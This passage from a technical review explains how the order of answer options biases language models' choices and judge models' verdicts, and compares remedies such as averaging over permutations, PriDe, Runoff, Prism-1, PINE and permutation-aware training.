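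Herasimchyk and colleagues changed the strength of attention relative to the residual connections in six models. The influence of early and late tokens shifted as predicted in all 24 comparisons, but the researchers did not measure choices between options.

The patching experiments on letters involve choices, but they show how a model produces an answer, not why reordering the options changes it. Wong and colleagues did not test position bias, and Lieberum and colleagues chose subjects on which Chinchilla did well. Ok and colleagues name targeted interventions on the internal causes of order effects as future work. One such test would take a question on which reordering changes the model's choice and copy the signals for each option from one order into the other. If the original choice returned, the change would have arisen while the model was evaluating the options. If it returned only when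 the tester patched the parts that produce the letter, the cause would lie in how the model binds options to letters.

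## Averaging over reordered lists

A tester can reduce an order effect without knowing where in the model it arises. The usual method is to ask the same question with the options in several orders and average each option's probability across those orders. If every option has appeared in every position and with every label, a preference for the first position or for the letter "A" should help all of them equally.

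### All permutations or only the rotations

Zheng and colleagues define the average over N orderings as:

P_avg(option i) = (1/N) Σₖ P(label of option i in ordering k)

The tester takes the option with the highest average as the model's choice. They can average over all permutations of the options or only the cyclic ones. The table shows how many times the model has to answer each question.

| Options | All permutations | Cyclic permutations |
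|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 4 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 10 |

In one example from *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. They had rounded the model's weights to 4 bits, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. The model answered "A" in all four rotations of the options, so it picked each option once. But averaged over the rotations, the correct answer, flashlights and extra batteries, received 38% of the probability, against 24% for the runner-up.

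The researchers selected this question because averaging fixes it, but averaging also helped across 1,200 questions from four tests. It raised accuracy from 49.4% to 54.8% for the unrounded Qwen3-0.6B and from 67.4% to 71.2% for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of each gain came from adding a second ordering. However, using only two of the four rotations doesn't balance the labels. If one order is heat, light, solar, electrical and the other starts with solar, only heat and solar are ever labeled A.

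Averaging also made the models less overconfident. With the answers listed in a single order, Qwen3-0.6B gave its chosen answer 68% of the probability on average but was right only 49% of the time. After averaging, it gave its chosen answer 58% and was right 55% of the time.

### What rotation leaves unbalanced

Rotating a list balances positions and labels but mostly keeps the same options next to each other. In the four rotations of heat, light, solar and electrical, light directly follows heat three times, and heat never directly follows light. Across all 24 permutations, each of these orders occurs six times.

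The 24 permutations of four options form six groups of four rotations, and the averages over different groups may favour different options, so the result can depend on the order the tester starts from. Khan and colleagues checked this by comparing the rotations of the original list with those of the reversed list. Qwen3-0.6B's choice differed 42% of the time with single orders, and on 19% of the questions after averaging over each group. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 28% and 15%.

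Ok and colleagues found a similar problem with using rotations to test stability. When a model chose the same option in all four rotations of a question, its choice still changed about one time in ten under another balanced set of four orderings.

The order of the unlikely options also affects which answer a model chooses. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, gave Qwen3-8B classification questions with 20 options. They had the model score each option on its own to find the three leading candidates, then rearranged only the other 17, so each candidate kept its position and letter. This changed 15.3% of the answers, compared with 17.8% when they shuffled the whole list. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%. Fixed bonuses for positions and letters can't easily explain these changes, because they would leave the odds among the three candidates the same.

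### Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities

In the earlier example, where the first-place bonus was 1.0, X would win 60% of the time without the bonus. Averaging X's probabilities from the two orders, 80% and 35%, gives 58%. Averaging the log-odds, 1.4 and −0.6, gives exactly X's advantage of 0.4, which corresponds to 60%.

Buchanan and Foster use this method to correct for position in their portfolio task:

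corrected gap = ½ × (gap in the original order − gap in the swapped order)

Each gap is the logit of "A" minus the logit of "B". The bonus is the same in both gaps, while the difference in value changes sign, so subtracting one gap from the other removes the bonus and keeps the difference in value.

The error from averaging probabilities grows with the bonus. X would average 54% with a bonus of 2 and 51% with a bonus of 4. Both averages are still above 50%, so with two options and a constant bonus, the choice of method affects only how strong the preference looks.

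For longer lists, the equivalent method is to average each option's log-probability over the rotations, then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If the bonuses are constant, every option receives the same average bonus, which the rescaling cancels. Khan and colleagues compared this method with averaging the probabilities and with a majority vote. All three were about equally accurate, but averaging log-probabilities left the fewest flips. For the 4-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B, the choice still differed between the original and reversed rotations on 27% of the questions, compared with 31% for averaged probabilities and 33% for a vote.

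### When the bonus is not constant

The correction for a pair assumes that the bonus is the same in both orders of that pair, but not that it is the same for every pair. The models that Yin and colleagues tested favoured the first of two excellent résumés and the second of two weak ones. Correcting each pair separately can account for this difference, unlike subtracting one fixed bonus from all pairs.

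The correction can fail if the bonus depends on which option comes first. Suppose X gets a bonus of 0.5 when listed first and Y gets 1.5. The corrected gap is then X's advantage plus half the difference between the bonuses:

0.4 + ½ × (0.5 − 1.5) = −0.1

The correction now favours Y, although X has the higher value. The tester can't detect the mistake from the two answers, because a constant bonus of 1.0 together with a real advantage of 0.1 for Y would produce the same two log-odds.

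Some variation in the bonus is harmless. If the first option's score counts for 20% more, the formula gives 1.1 times the true difference in value, so the better option still scores higher.

Correcting for position also doesn't remove the influence of other options on the list. Buchanan and Foster added a third portfolio that was worse than the first two on both return and risk. The position-corrected log-odds between the first two should have stayed the same, but the researchers' index implies an average shift of at least 2.7 for Gemma 4 31B. Llama 3.1 8B was the most stable, with an implied shift of at least 0.16. A preference that shifts in this way applies only to the list on which it was measured, even if the correction for position is perfect.

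### PriDe: estimating the label preference once

Asking every question in several orders multiplies the cost. Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe in 2023 as a cheaper method. It assumes that the probability of a label is proportional to two factors multiplied together: the model's general preference for that label, called the prior, and its belief in the option that carries it. The method has four steps:

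1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each label over the rotations, then apply softmax. Each label has carried every option once, so the options contribute equally to all the labels, and the differences that remain are the prior.
3. Average the priors from all the sampled questions.
4. Ask each remaining question once, divide the probability of each label by its prior, and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

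Suppose the prior is 40% for A, 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D. On a new question, the model gives the four letters 45%, 15%, 30% and 10%. Dividing by the prior and rescaling gives 27%, 12%, 36% and 24%, so the answer changes from A to C. With four options and a 5% sample, the model answers each question 1.15 times on average rather than four times.

PriDe doesn't require knowing the right answers. In tests on 20 models, Zheng and colleagues found that it reduced bias more than full or cyclic averaging, especially when computation was limited, and usually raised accuracy. The estimated priors were similar whether the sample was 2% or 20% of the questions. A prior estimated on one subject also worked on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence.

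Ok and colleagues later tested PriDe on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They compared it with a method that asks each question twice, with the options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies the two probabilities each option receives. The table shows the results for questions with at least three options.

| Method | Accuracy gap between letters | Pairs of models whose ranking depends on the order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions always answered wrongly with the same option |
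|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe spread the answers more evenly across the letters but left the flip rate almost unchanged, because it stopped 3.5% of the questions from flipping and caused another 2.7% to start flipping. If every question had the same prior, dividing it out would make the answers agree in every order. The remaining flips could come from priors that vary between questions or from errors in estimating the prior, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

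Combining an order with its reverse removed about a third of the flips. However, on about two in five of the questions that stopped flipping, the model settled on a wrong answer, usually the one it had already chosen most often. A lower flip rate alone therefore does not show that a correction has improved the model's answers.

Reversing the list also cancels only some letter preferences. It swaps the options at A and D, and those at B and C. A preference that falls steadily from A to D cancels completely, but a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. If a model favours only A, the combined score favours the options originally listed at A and D. In models' actual preferences on four-option questions, about half of the unevenness remained on average.

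*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes CalibraEval, one of the corrections that followed PriDe. CalibraEval learns a function that maps the observed probabilities to unbiased ones, instead of dividing them by a single prior. The paper's own method trains the model to be less sensitive to order.

### Randomising the order

Asking each question once, with its options in a random order, takes the least compute. Every option then has the same chance of benefiting from a favoured position, so no option gains systematically over many questions. But as Yin and colleagues point out, this only randomises which option benefits, so each choice remains as biased as before.

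In the example with X and Y, the model at temperature zero picks whichever option comes first. If the order is random, X therefore wins half the time, despite its advantage. Averaging the log-odds over both orders cancels the bonus for coming first within the question, so X wins every time.

At temperature 1, randomising the order and averaging the probabilities both lead to X being chosen 58% of the time in the long run. Randomising may therefore be enough to estimate a model's average behaviour over many questions. But someone who needs a single decision, such as a job applicant, still faces either an 80% or a 35% chance, depending on the order used.

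### How averaging can hide a preference

Testing both orders can still miss a preference if the tester sees only the model's choices. *AI AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models prefer products and scientific papers described by a model over those described by a person. It presented every pair in both orders but warned that a strong bias towards the first item could still hide much of the preference.

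In their example, position decides 80% of the choices, and the text written by a model wins 90% of the rest. Each text comes first half the time, so the choices decided by position split evenly between the two. The observed preference is:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

If position decided every choice, the result would be 50%, however strong the preference.

Laurito and colleagues describe the 80% as the share of choices that go to the first item, which overstates the masking. The model in the example would choose the first item 90% of the time, because when content decides, the winning text also comes first half the time. If a model chooses the first item 80% of the time, position decides only 60% of its choices on this account, and a 90% preference would appear as 66%. The additive model gives a similar figure, 69%.

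The effect can still be large. When choosing products, GPT-4 picked the first item 75% of the time and Llama 3 70B did so 83% of the time. An 83% first-item share limits the observed preference to 67%. In one test, Llama preferred GPT-3.5's product descriptions to human ones 64% of the time, close to that limit. If the 83% comes from that test, the preference without position effects would be about 91%. The 67% limit can't apply to every test, because Llama chose GPT-4's descriptions as much as 89% of the time. Laurito and colleagues did not adjust their main results for this masking.

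Log-odds avoid the problem because they still reflect a difference in value between the options when the model nearly always picks whichever is listed first. A tester who can't access the log-odds can ask again at a higher temperature, which may reveal the preference.

### Models that hide their probabilities

Many commercial models return only text, so testers must estimate probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues sampled 100 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo to do this. At that rate, four rotations take 400 answers per question. The estimates are also rough. If an answer's true probability is 60%, its share of 100 samples is typically off by about 5 percentage points.

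Estimating log-odds is harder still. If a model gives the second position 0.1% of the probability, 100 sampled answers will usually include none for that position. The estimated log-odds are then undefined, even though the position bonus may be masking a clear preference.

An alternative that takes less compute is to ask once in each order and take a majority vote. With two options, the vote is tied whenever the model picks the same position both times, and many tests of judge models record that result as a tie.

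A model can also answer the same question differently when the options stay in the same order. Ok and colleagues measured this for three closed models on MMLU by comparing pairs of answers to the same ordering with pairs of answers to different orderings.

| Model | Answers differ, same order | Answers differ, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
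| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers clearly more often when the order changed than when it stayed the same. For the other two models, averaging over orders on these questions would mostly smooth out random variation, and averaging over repeated runs in the same order would do that as well.

Huang and colleagues got a different result for GPT-6 Luna, which answered repeated requests identically in their tests. Shuffling the options still changed 13.2% of its answers on average. The two teams used different prompts and questions, so the amount of random variation probably depends on the setup.

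### Runoff: narrowing the field before choosing

Huang and colleagues proposed a method called Runoff in October 2026, mainly for decision models that answer in a single pass. It works in two steps:

1. **Consider.** The model sees each option alone and answers whether it is correct. The score is the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Runoff keeps the smallest group of top options that holds at least 99% of the probability and has at least three members.
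2. **Choose.** Runoff ranks the remaining options by their scores, shows them to the model in every rotation of that ranking, and averages their log-probabilities.

Neither step uses the original order of the list, so Runoff gives the same answer for every ordering, as long as the model answers identical requests identically and no two options have the same score.

Rotating the full list of K options requires the model to read K² options in total. Runoff requires it to read K + m², where m is the number of options that reach the second step. With 20 options and four finalists, that is 36 instead of 400. Runoff saves nothing on short lists. With three options, all of them finalists, the model reads 12 instead of 9. On Qwen3-8B, Runoff cut the time per question from 308 to 77 milliseconds for a 20-option banking task but raised it from 67 to 77 milliseconds for a test with three to six options.

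The next table gives average results for Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B on two classification tasks.

| Options | Answers changed by shuffling, single order | Answers changed, rotations averaged | Answers changed, Runoff | Accuracy, rotations averaged | Accuracy, Runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 5.7% | 2.5% | 0% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 3.8% | 0% | 84.3% | 84.2% |
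| 20 | 14.4% | 8.0% | 0% | 74.5% | 73.8% |

(With two options, the rotations already include every order, so the remaining 0.3% probably comes from small numerical differences.)

Runoff does worse on questions that require reasoning, because the first step more often eliminates the correct answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, Gemma 4 12B scored 57.0% with Runoff and 60.1% with averaged rotations. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 51.6% and 53.1%. But Runoff made the answers much more stable. With averaged rotations, shuffling the options still changed 24.7% of Qwen's answers.

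Runoff needs only the probabilities of a model's answers, so it also works with closed decision models that report them. Some of these models return slightly different probabilities for identical requests, which can change the group of finalists. With Runoff, shuffling the options still changed 0.9% of Jev 1.13's answers and 1.4% of Mercury Decide's, compared with 2.2% and 5.4% when the researchers averaged the rotations.

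They also tried Runoff in an agent that operates a computer by choosing what to click. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the agent solved 27 of 316 tasks with Runoff and 21 without it. With a smaller model, it solved 14 with Runoff and 9 without it. Each setup ran only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

A method can give the same answer every time and still be influenced by order. Runoff always shows the same finalists in the same set of rotations, so any effect of which options are next to each other stays fixed instead of cancelling out. A different arrangement of the same finalists could produce a different winner.

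## Training and designing models to ignore order

Averaging over orders and Runoff leave the model unchanged but usually take more compute than asking once. Developers can instead change the model so that a single query is enough. Training can make a model less sensitive to order, and changing how it processes the list can eliminate order effects altogether.

### Training on reordered lists

The simplest approach is to shuffle the options during training. In *Prism-1*, Teng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B this way on 9,100 questions, such as which of 20 requests a bank customer is making. Before fine-tuning, shuffling the test options once changed 11.9% of Gemma's answers and 20.0% of Qwen's. After three passes through the training data, it still changed about 6% of each model's answers.

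Removing the letters would not solve the problem either. Before training, moving the options changed at least as many answers when each option kept its letter as when it took a new one. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models that process images remain sensitive to order when the options have no letters.

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* adds a reward for agreement between orders. It builds on GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. Ordinary GRPO treats each ordering of a question as a separate prompt, so it has no extra penalty for answers that change with the order. The permutation-aware version works in four steps:

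1. Write each question in several orders. Two options need two orders. For four options, the method uses the four rotations and the reversed list, which changes which options follow which.
2. Sample eight answers in each order and translate each letter back into the option it stands for.
3. Give each answer +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. With four options, add another +1 if it matches the most common choice across all 40 answers, and −1 if it doesn't. With two options, compare each answer with one from the other order instead. (Length and format also count slightly.)
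4. Compute (r − μ) / σ for each answer, where r is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the orders together. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely.

With four options, a right answer that disagrees with the majority answer gets a total reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer that agrees with it. So if a model is usually wrong on a question, the reward for agreement works against the reward for being right. Doubling the weight on agreement raised the share of consistent choices on one test from 88.0% to 88.6%, but accuracy fell from 77.6% to 76.5%.

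The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and tested them on seven benchmarks, with the answer options in every possible order. In four benchmarks, the model picks the better of two answers, and the other three are multiple-choice exams. The table shows averages for Llama.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Same choice in both orders, comparisons | Accuracy, comparisons | Accuracy, exams |
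|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, immediate answer | 29% | 54% | 52% |
| Untrained, step by step | 64% | 61% | 57% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 75% | 69% | 62% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO, immediate answer | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Permutation-aware GRPO, step by step | 79% | 73% | 63% |

The paper's main results compare the first row with the last, which overstates the method's effect. Step-by-step reasoning alone accounts for much of the improvement, and ordinary GRPO for most of the rest. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the permutation-aware version raised the share of consistent comparisons by about 4 percentage points for Llama, 6 for Qwen3-8B and 1 for Qwen3-32B.

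It also scored lower than other methods on some tests. On JudgeBench, which asks for the more correct of two answers, Qwen3-32B was right 59.4% of the time after this training, compared with 61.4% after ordinary GRPO.

The training also did not teach Llama to ignore order in general. During training, the options moved while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. When the researchers tested the model the same way on PreferenceBench, another comparison test, it made the same choice 87% of the time. This fell to 63% when they changed only the letters, and to 67% when they moved the options together with their letters.

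### Penalising the position bonus

Buchanan and Foster acted on the logits directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to follow a chosen attitude to risk in the portfolio task, mainly by training the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" to match the difference in value under that attitude. Two extra penalties discouraged a lean towards one letter:

- When both options are the same portfolio, the gap should be zero, so the penalty grows with its size.
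- When a pair appears in both orders, the two gaps should be equal and opposite, so the penalty grows with the size of their sum.

The sum of the two gaps is twice the position bonus, so the second penalty pushes the bonus towards zero without weakening the preference.

With two symmetry penalties, the model with the lower target for risk aversion chose the first option 49.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for an earlier fine-tuned model without them. The reflexivity index, which is 1 when the model treats two copies of a portfolio equally, rose from 0.606 to 0.994. The original Llama scored 0.836, so the earlier fine-tuning had made the position bias worse. The newer model also had several other penalties and a different target scale for its logits, so the symmetry penalties may not explain the whole improvement. For the more risk-averse model, the index was already 0.997 without the symmetry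 penalties and fell to 0.987 with them.

Some other kinds of consistency got slightly worse. In the more risk-averse model, five of 120 sets of three portfolios now produced a cycle, such as preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and the score for avoiding cycles fell from 0.999 to 0.958. In the less risk-averse model, the score for continuity fell from 0.967 to 0.933. Continuity means that the model's preference switches at some point as a portfolio gradually improves from worse than a reference portfolio to better. Buchanan and Foster tested only new sets of portfolios, so it is unknown whether the symmetry would carry over to other kinds of choice.

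### Symmetric attention between options

A model trained to ignore order can still respond to it. In 2024, Wang and colleagues removed that ability with PINE, a method that needs no training. It changes the two parts of attention that depend on order, the causal mask and the position encoding.

PINE lets the tokens of each option attend to every other option, including later ones, while the words within an option keep their normal order. It also replaces the options' original positions with new ones based on attention. For each option, the model computes how strongly that option attends to each of the others without position encodings, averaged over their length, and PINE places the options with higher scores closer to it. Since this calculation doesn't use the original order, that order can't affect the answer.

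PINE's gains in accuracy were less clear. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, Llama 3 70B scored 87.6% with PINE and 78.9% with ordinary processing and the answers in random order. But the ordinary model scored 87.8% when the better answer always came first and 80.3% when it always came second. Random order should give a score of about 84%, halfway between the two, so the real gain may be closer to 4 points than 9. On the full benchmark, PINE's 77.4% was almost exactly halfway between the ordinary model's scores for the two fixed orders.

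PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing when the model was given two answers, and eight times as long when it had to find a fact in 20 documents. On the document task, PINE raised accuracy by 1.2 points with 10 documents but lowered it by 2.0 points with 20.

### Scoring each option on its own

An order-invariant model's preference between two options can still depend on which other options are listed. Suppose a model prefers heat to light by two to one on the radiator question, in every order. If adding the irrelevant option "sound" makes it prefer light to heat, again in every order, the model is still order-invariant.

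Teng and colleagues therefore also require independence from rivals, meaning that adding an option should not change the relative odds of the others. A new option may win, but it can't change which of the old ones ranks highest. A 1959 theorem by R. Duncan Luce shows that if every option has some chance of winning, an order-invariant model is independent of rivals only if its probabilities are the softmax of scores that each depend only on the question and one option. Comparing each option with one fixed reference option gives such a score, because the odds between the two don't depend on the rest of the list.

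Prism-1, which Teng and colleagues introduced in October 2026, scores all the options in a single pass. The model reads the question once, then reads each option in its own block, and every block starts at the same position. A block can attend to the question and to itself but not to other blocks. At the end of each block, the model judges whether that option is correct, which gives the same kind of yes-or-no score that Runoff uses to pick its finalists. Unlike Runoff, Prism-1 does not then compare the options with each other.

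They tested Prism-1 on five sets of questions with 2 to 20 options. Each cell in the table gives the result for Gemma 4 12B, then Qwen3-8B. The last column shows how often at least one of ten irrelevant options could change the choice among the original options when added to the list.

| Method | Accuracy, original order | Answers changed by a shuffle | Right in both orders | Choice changed by an added option |
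|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, trained on shuffled lists | 80.4% / 77.9% | 7.1% / 7.4% | 77.8% / 74.3% | 11.7% / 11.6% |
| The same, averaged over rotations | 81.0% / 77.9% | 2.3% / 3.0% | 80.5% / 76.6% | 4.0% / 4.8% |
| Set-LLM | 75.5% / 72.1% | 0% / 0% | 75.5% / 72.1% | 11.2% / 15.7% |
| Set-Based Prompting, untrained | 48.1% / 50.9% | 0% / 0% | 48.1% / 50.9% | 34.1% / 28.6% |
| Prism-1 | 79.5% / 78.0% | 0% / 0% | 79.5% / 78.0% | 0% / 0% |

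Set-LLM and Set-Based Prompting also give all options the same starting position, but they take the decision from tokens that attend to the whole list. Both are order-invariant, yet an added option could still change many of their choices. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) describes its design as losing no accuracy or speed. Teng and colleagues found it less accurate than the letter method, though they had to rebuild it because its code isn't public.

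Prism-1 was roughly as accurate as the letter method in the original order, and scored 1.6 and 3.7 points higher when an answer had to be right in both orders. Averaging over rotations did about as well on the both-orders measure but took more computation.

In these tests, being able to compare the options helped models little or not at all. Letting the options attend to each other, with everything else unchanged, cut accuracy by 5.2 points for Gemma and 2.9 for Qwen. Adding a small network that compared the options after the model had read them raised accuracy by less than a point. But these results come mostly from questions on which each option can be judged separately.

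### When a stable answer is still wrong

A model can ignore option order and still answer badly, for example by always picking the longest option. With Set-Based Prompting, Gemma's answers on the banking task never change when the options are shuffled, but only 25% of them are correct, compared with 92% with the letter method.

Sorting the options alphabetically before asking also makes the answers order-invariant, without changing the model. But this only hides the position bias, because the model always sees the options in the same order. When Teng and colleagues sorted the same options from Z to A instead, 7.2% of Gemma's answers and 8.5% of Qwen's changed.

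Testing in only one order can also make an order-invariant model look less accurate than a biased one. On a task asking which of two headlines drew more clicks, the letter method was more accurate than Prism-1 in a single order, by 11 points with Gemma and 6 with Qwen. Swapping the headlines changed 22% of the letter method's answers with Gemma and 30% with Qwen, and its lead disappeared.

Prism-1 may also transfer less well to new tasks. On JevBench, the only question set with no related training questions, it trailed the letter method by 3.6 and 4.1 points. With only 139 questions, this difference was significant in just one of six comparisons. Set-LLM trailed by 16 and 12 points on the same questions. Without fine-tuning, Prism-1 answered only about 30% of a separate set of questions correctly.

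Whether "none of the above" is correct depends on the other options but not on their order, so a model should be order-invariant here, but its score for each option should depend on the others. The same applies to picking the odd one out. Duplicate options could also make a model seem unsure. If Prism-1 gives X 60% and Y 40%, adding an exact copy of X leaves X and its copy with 37.5% each and Y with 25%. X still beats Y, but with a lower probability. Merging duplicates before asking the question avoids this.

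Order invariance is the wrong aim when the order carries information, as in a list of events by date or search results by relevance. PINE treats the order as meaningless, so it would discard this information. One solution is to write the information into the text, for example by putting the date or search rank next to each option, so that it stays with the option when the list changes. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), which also hides the options from each other, takes a similar approach when one decision depends on another. The system can write the earlier answer into the later request.

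## Verdicts of judge models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, because human grading is slow and expensive. In pairwise judging, the judge model reads a question and two answers and decides which answer is better. Sometimes it can also declare a tie. Testers combine many verdicts into a win rate or leaderboard rank for each system, and developers also use the verdicts as training data.

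### How a biased judge changes a ranking

Suppose two systems are equally good and the judge picks the first answer 70% of the time. If the tester always lists system X first, X wins 70 to 30. That is a lead of about 147 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess that some leaderboards use. The bias can also reverse a real difference. If X would lose 40 to 60 without the bias, the additive model predicts that it will win 61 to 39 when it always comes first.

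Asking the judge to compare each pair in both orders exposes its position bias. If it picks the first answer 70% of the time and its two verdicts are independent, it picks the first answer both times on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and the second answer both times on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The verdicts contradict each other on these 58% of pairs, because each system wins once. On the other 42%, the same system wins both times, and each system wins half of these pairs.

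The 58% figure depends on the draws being independent. A judge that always gives the same verdict on a given prompt could pick the first answer 70% of the time and contradict itself on between 40% and 100% of the pairs.

### The first studies of judge models

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three judge models for position bias. GPT-3.5 answered each of 80 questions twice, and each judge compared the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the verdict changed with the order, all three mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Claude-v1's bias came partly from a preference for the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants reduced the share of pairs on which it favoured the first answer from 75% to 11%.

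The pairs were deliberately hard, since both answers came from the same model. When the two answers were identical, the judges always declared a tie. When GPT-4o was shown two copies of a portfolio, it almost always chose the same letter, but it had no option to declare a tie.

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that changing the order of the answers was enough to manipulate a quality ranking.

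### Consistency and the favoured side

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, tested 15 judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models. They used three measures:

- **Repetition stability** is how often a judge gives the same verdict when asked the same question again.
- **Position consistency** is how often it picks the same answer after a swap.
- **Preference fairness** is how evenly its leaning is divided between the two positions.

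Like the flip rate, position consistency doesn't show which side a judge favours. Preference fairness does.

Shi and colleagues found that the bias depends strongly on the gap in quality between the answers, but not on their difference in length. It is strongest when the answers are close in quality, as it is in other choices between nearly equal options. The bias is therefore most likely to affect leaderboards when they compare systems of similar strength, which are the comparisons that matter most.

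A judge model that gives the same verdicts on repeated runs is not necessarily reliable, since a judge that always picks the same position is perfectly repeatable. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 16 judges and found that Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, scoring 0.992 out of 1. It was also among the most position-biased, and its agreement with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench was the third lowest.

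Judge models vary widely in how sensitive they are to answer order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and counted the verdicts that failed to reverse. The failure rate was 76% for Llama 3 8B, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Written reasoning does not reliably reduce position bias in judges. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges that skipped it had fewer extreme disagreements between their verdicts on the two answer orders, although their average disagreement sometimes grew.

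### A thousand pairs of summaries

*BayesJudge*, published in October 2026, tested three judges on 1,000 pairs of summaries sampled from SummEval, a collection of news articles summarised by 16 systems. The judges compared each pair in both orders at temperature zero, answering A or B, or C for a tie. The table shows how many verdicts changed after the swap.

| Judge | Pairs with a changed verdict | Second summary both times | First summary both times | Other changes |
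|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 794 | 1 | 113 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 273 | 27 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 68 | 38 | 36 |

(The "other changes" are probably mostly pairs on which the judge declared a tie in one order only.)

Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in both orders on about 79% of all pairs, and gave a stable verdict on only about 9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was stable on about 86%, and its remaining lean towards the second summary was much weaker. Haiku's unstable verdicts therefore can't be explained just by the summaries being too similar to compare.

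The second summary was always labelled "Assistant B", so the preference for it could be due to its position or its letter. The direction of the preference may also differ on other tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, whereas it favoured the second summary in the summary comparisons.

### Counting contradictions as ties

The simplest remedy for position bias is to ask the judge in both orders, declare a winner only if the same answer wins twice, and count every other result as a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed this rule in 2023 as the conservative option, and researchers still use it. For example, *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) applied it to 500 pairs of chatbot replies.

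The rule stops a system from winning just because its answer comes first, but it also discards information. A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, or that the judge's bias was larger than the difference between them. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule would turn at least 908 of the 1,000 pairs of summaries into ties. The eight people who rated the same pairs preferred one summary to the other about 85% of the time.

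The number of ties therefore depends on the judge as well as on the systems being compared. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would produce far fewer ties on the same pairs, so a new system could look equal to another system under one judge and clearly better under a different one.

The win rate also depends on how the tester scores ties. If X has a scaled advantage of 0.4, it would win 60% of the time with an unbiased judge. With the judge that picks the first of two equal answers 70% of the time, and with independent draws, X wins in both orders on 30% of pairs, its rival does so on 14%, and the remaining 56% are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives X a win rate of 58%, the same as averaging all the verdicts, while dropping the ties gives 69%.

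Dropping the ties exaggerates a system's advantage because the system has to win in both orders, which doubles the log-odds from 0.4 to 0.8. The position bonus cancels out, so halving the log-odds recovers the true advantage, but only if the draws are independent and the pairs are alike. It wouldn't work for a judge at temperature zero.

Giving the judge worked examples can reduce contradictions. In the 2023 study, three examples raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, though the researchers warned that consistent verdicts may still be wrong. Telling a judge to be fair is riskier. Padolsey's *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, written for the Collective Intelligence Project, reports tests in which an instruction to avoid position bias increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 percentage points with one style of label.

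### Estimating the order effect

Another remedy keeps every verdict and estimates the bias from the data. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the additive model without the position bonus. Each system has one score, and the gap between two scores determines how often one system beats the other.

DIAL, which Cai and colleagues introduced in September 2026, puts the bonus back into the equation and estimates it separately for each judge. After fitting the equation, the tester ranks the systems by their scores alone.

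Cai and colleagues prove when the data can separate the bonus from the scores. Showing a pair in both orders is enough, but so is a triangle of single comparisons. Suppose X comes before Y, Y before Z and X before Z. Adding the log-odds that X beats Y to the log-odds that Y beats Z, then subtracting the log-odds that X beats Z, cancels all three scores and leaves exactly one bonus. (To rank every system, the comparisons must also link them all, directly or through others.)

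A judge's position bias can't be separated from differences in quality if new systems always come first and older baselines second. The bias would look the same as every new system being better by a fixed amount. Reversing the order in some of the comparisons solves this, but collecting more verdicts in the same order doesn't.

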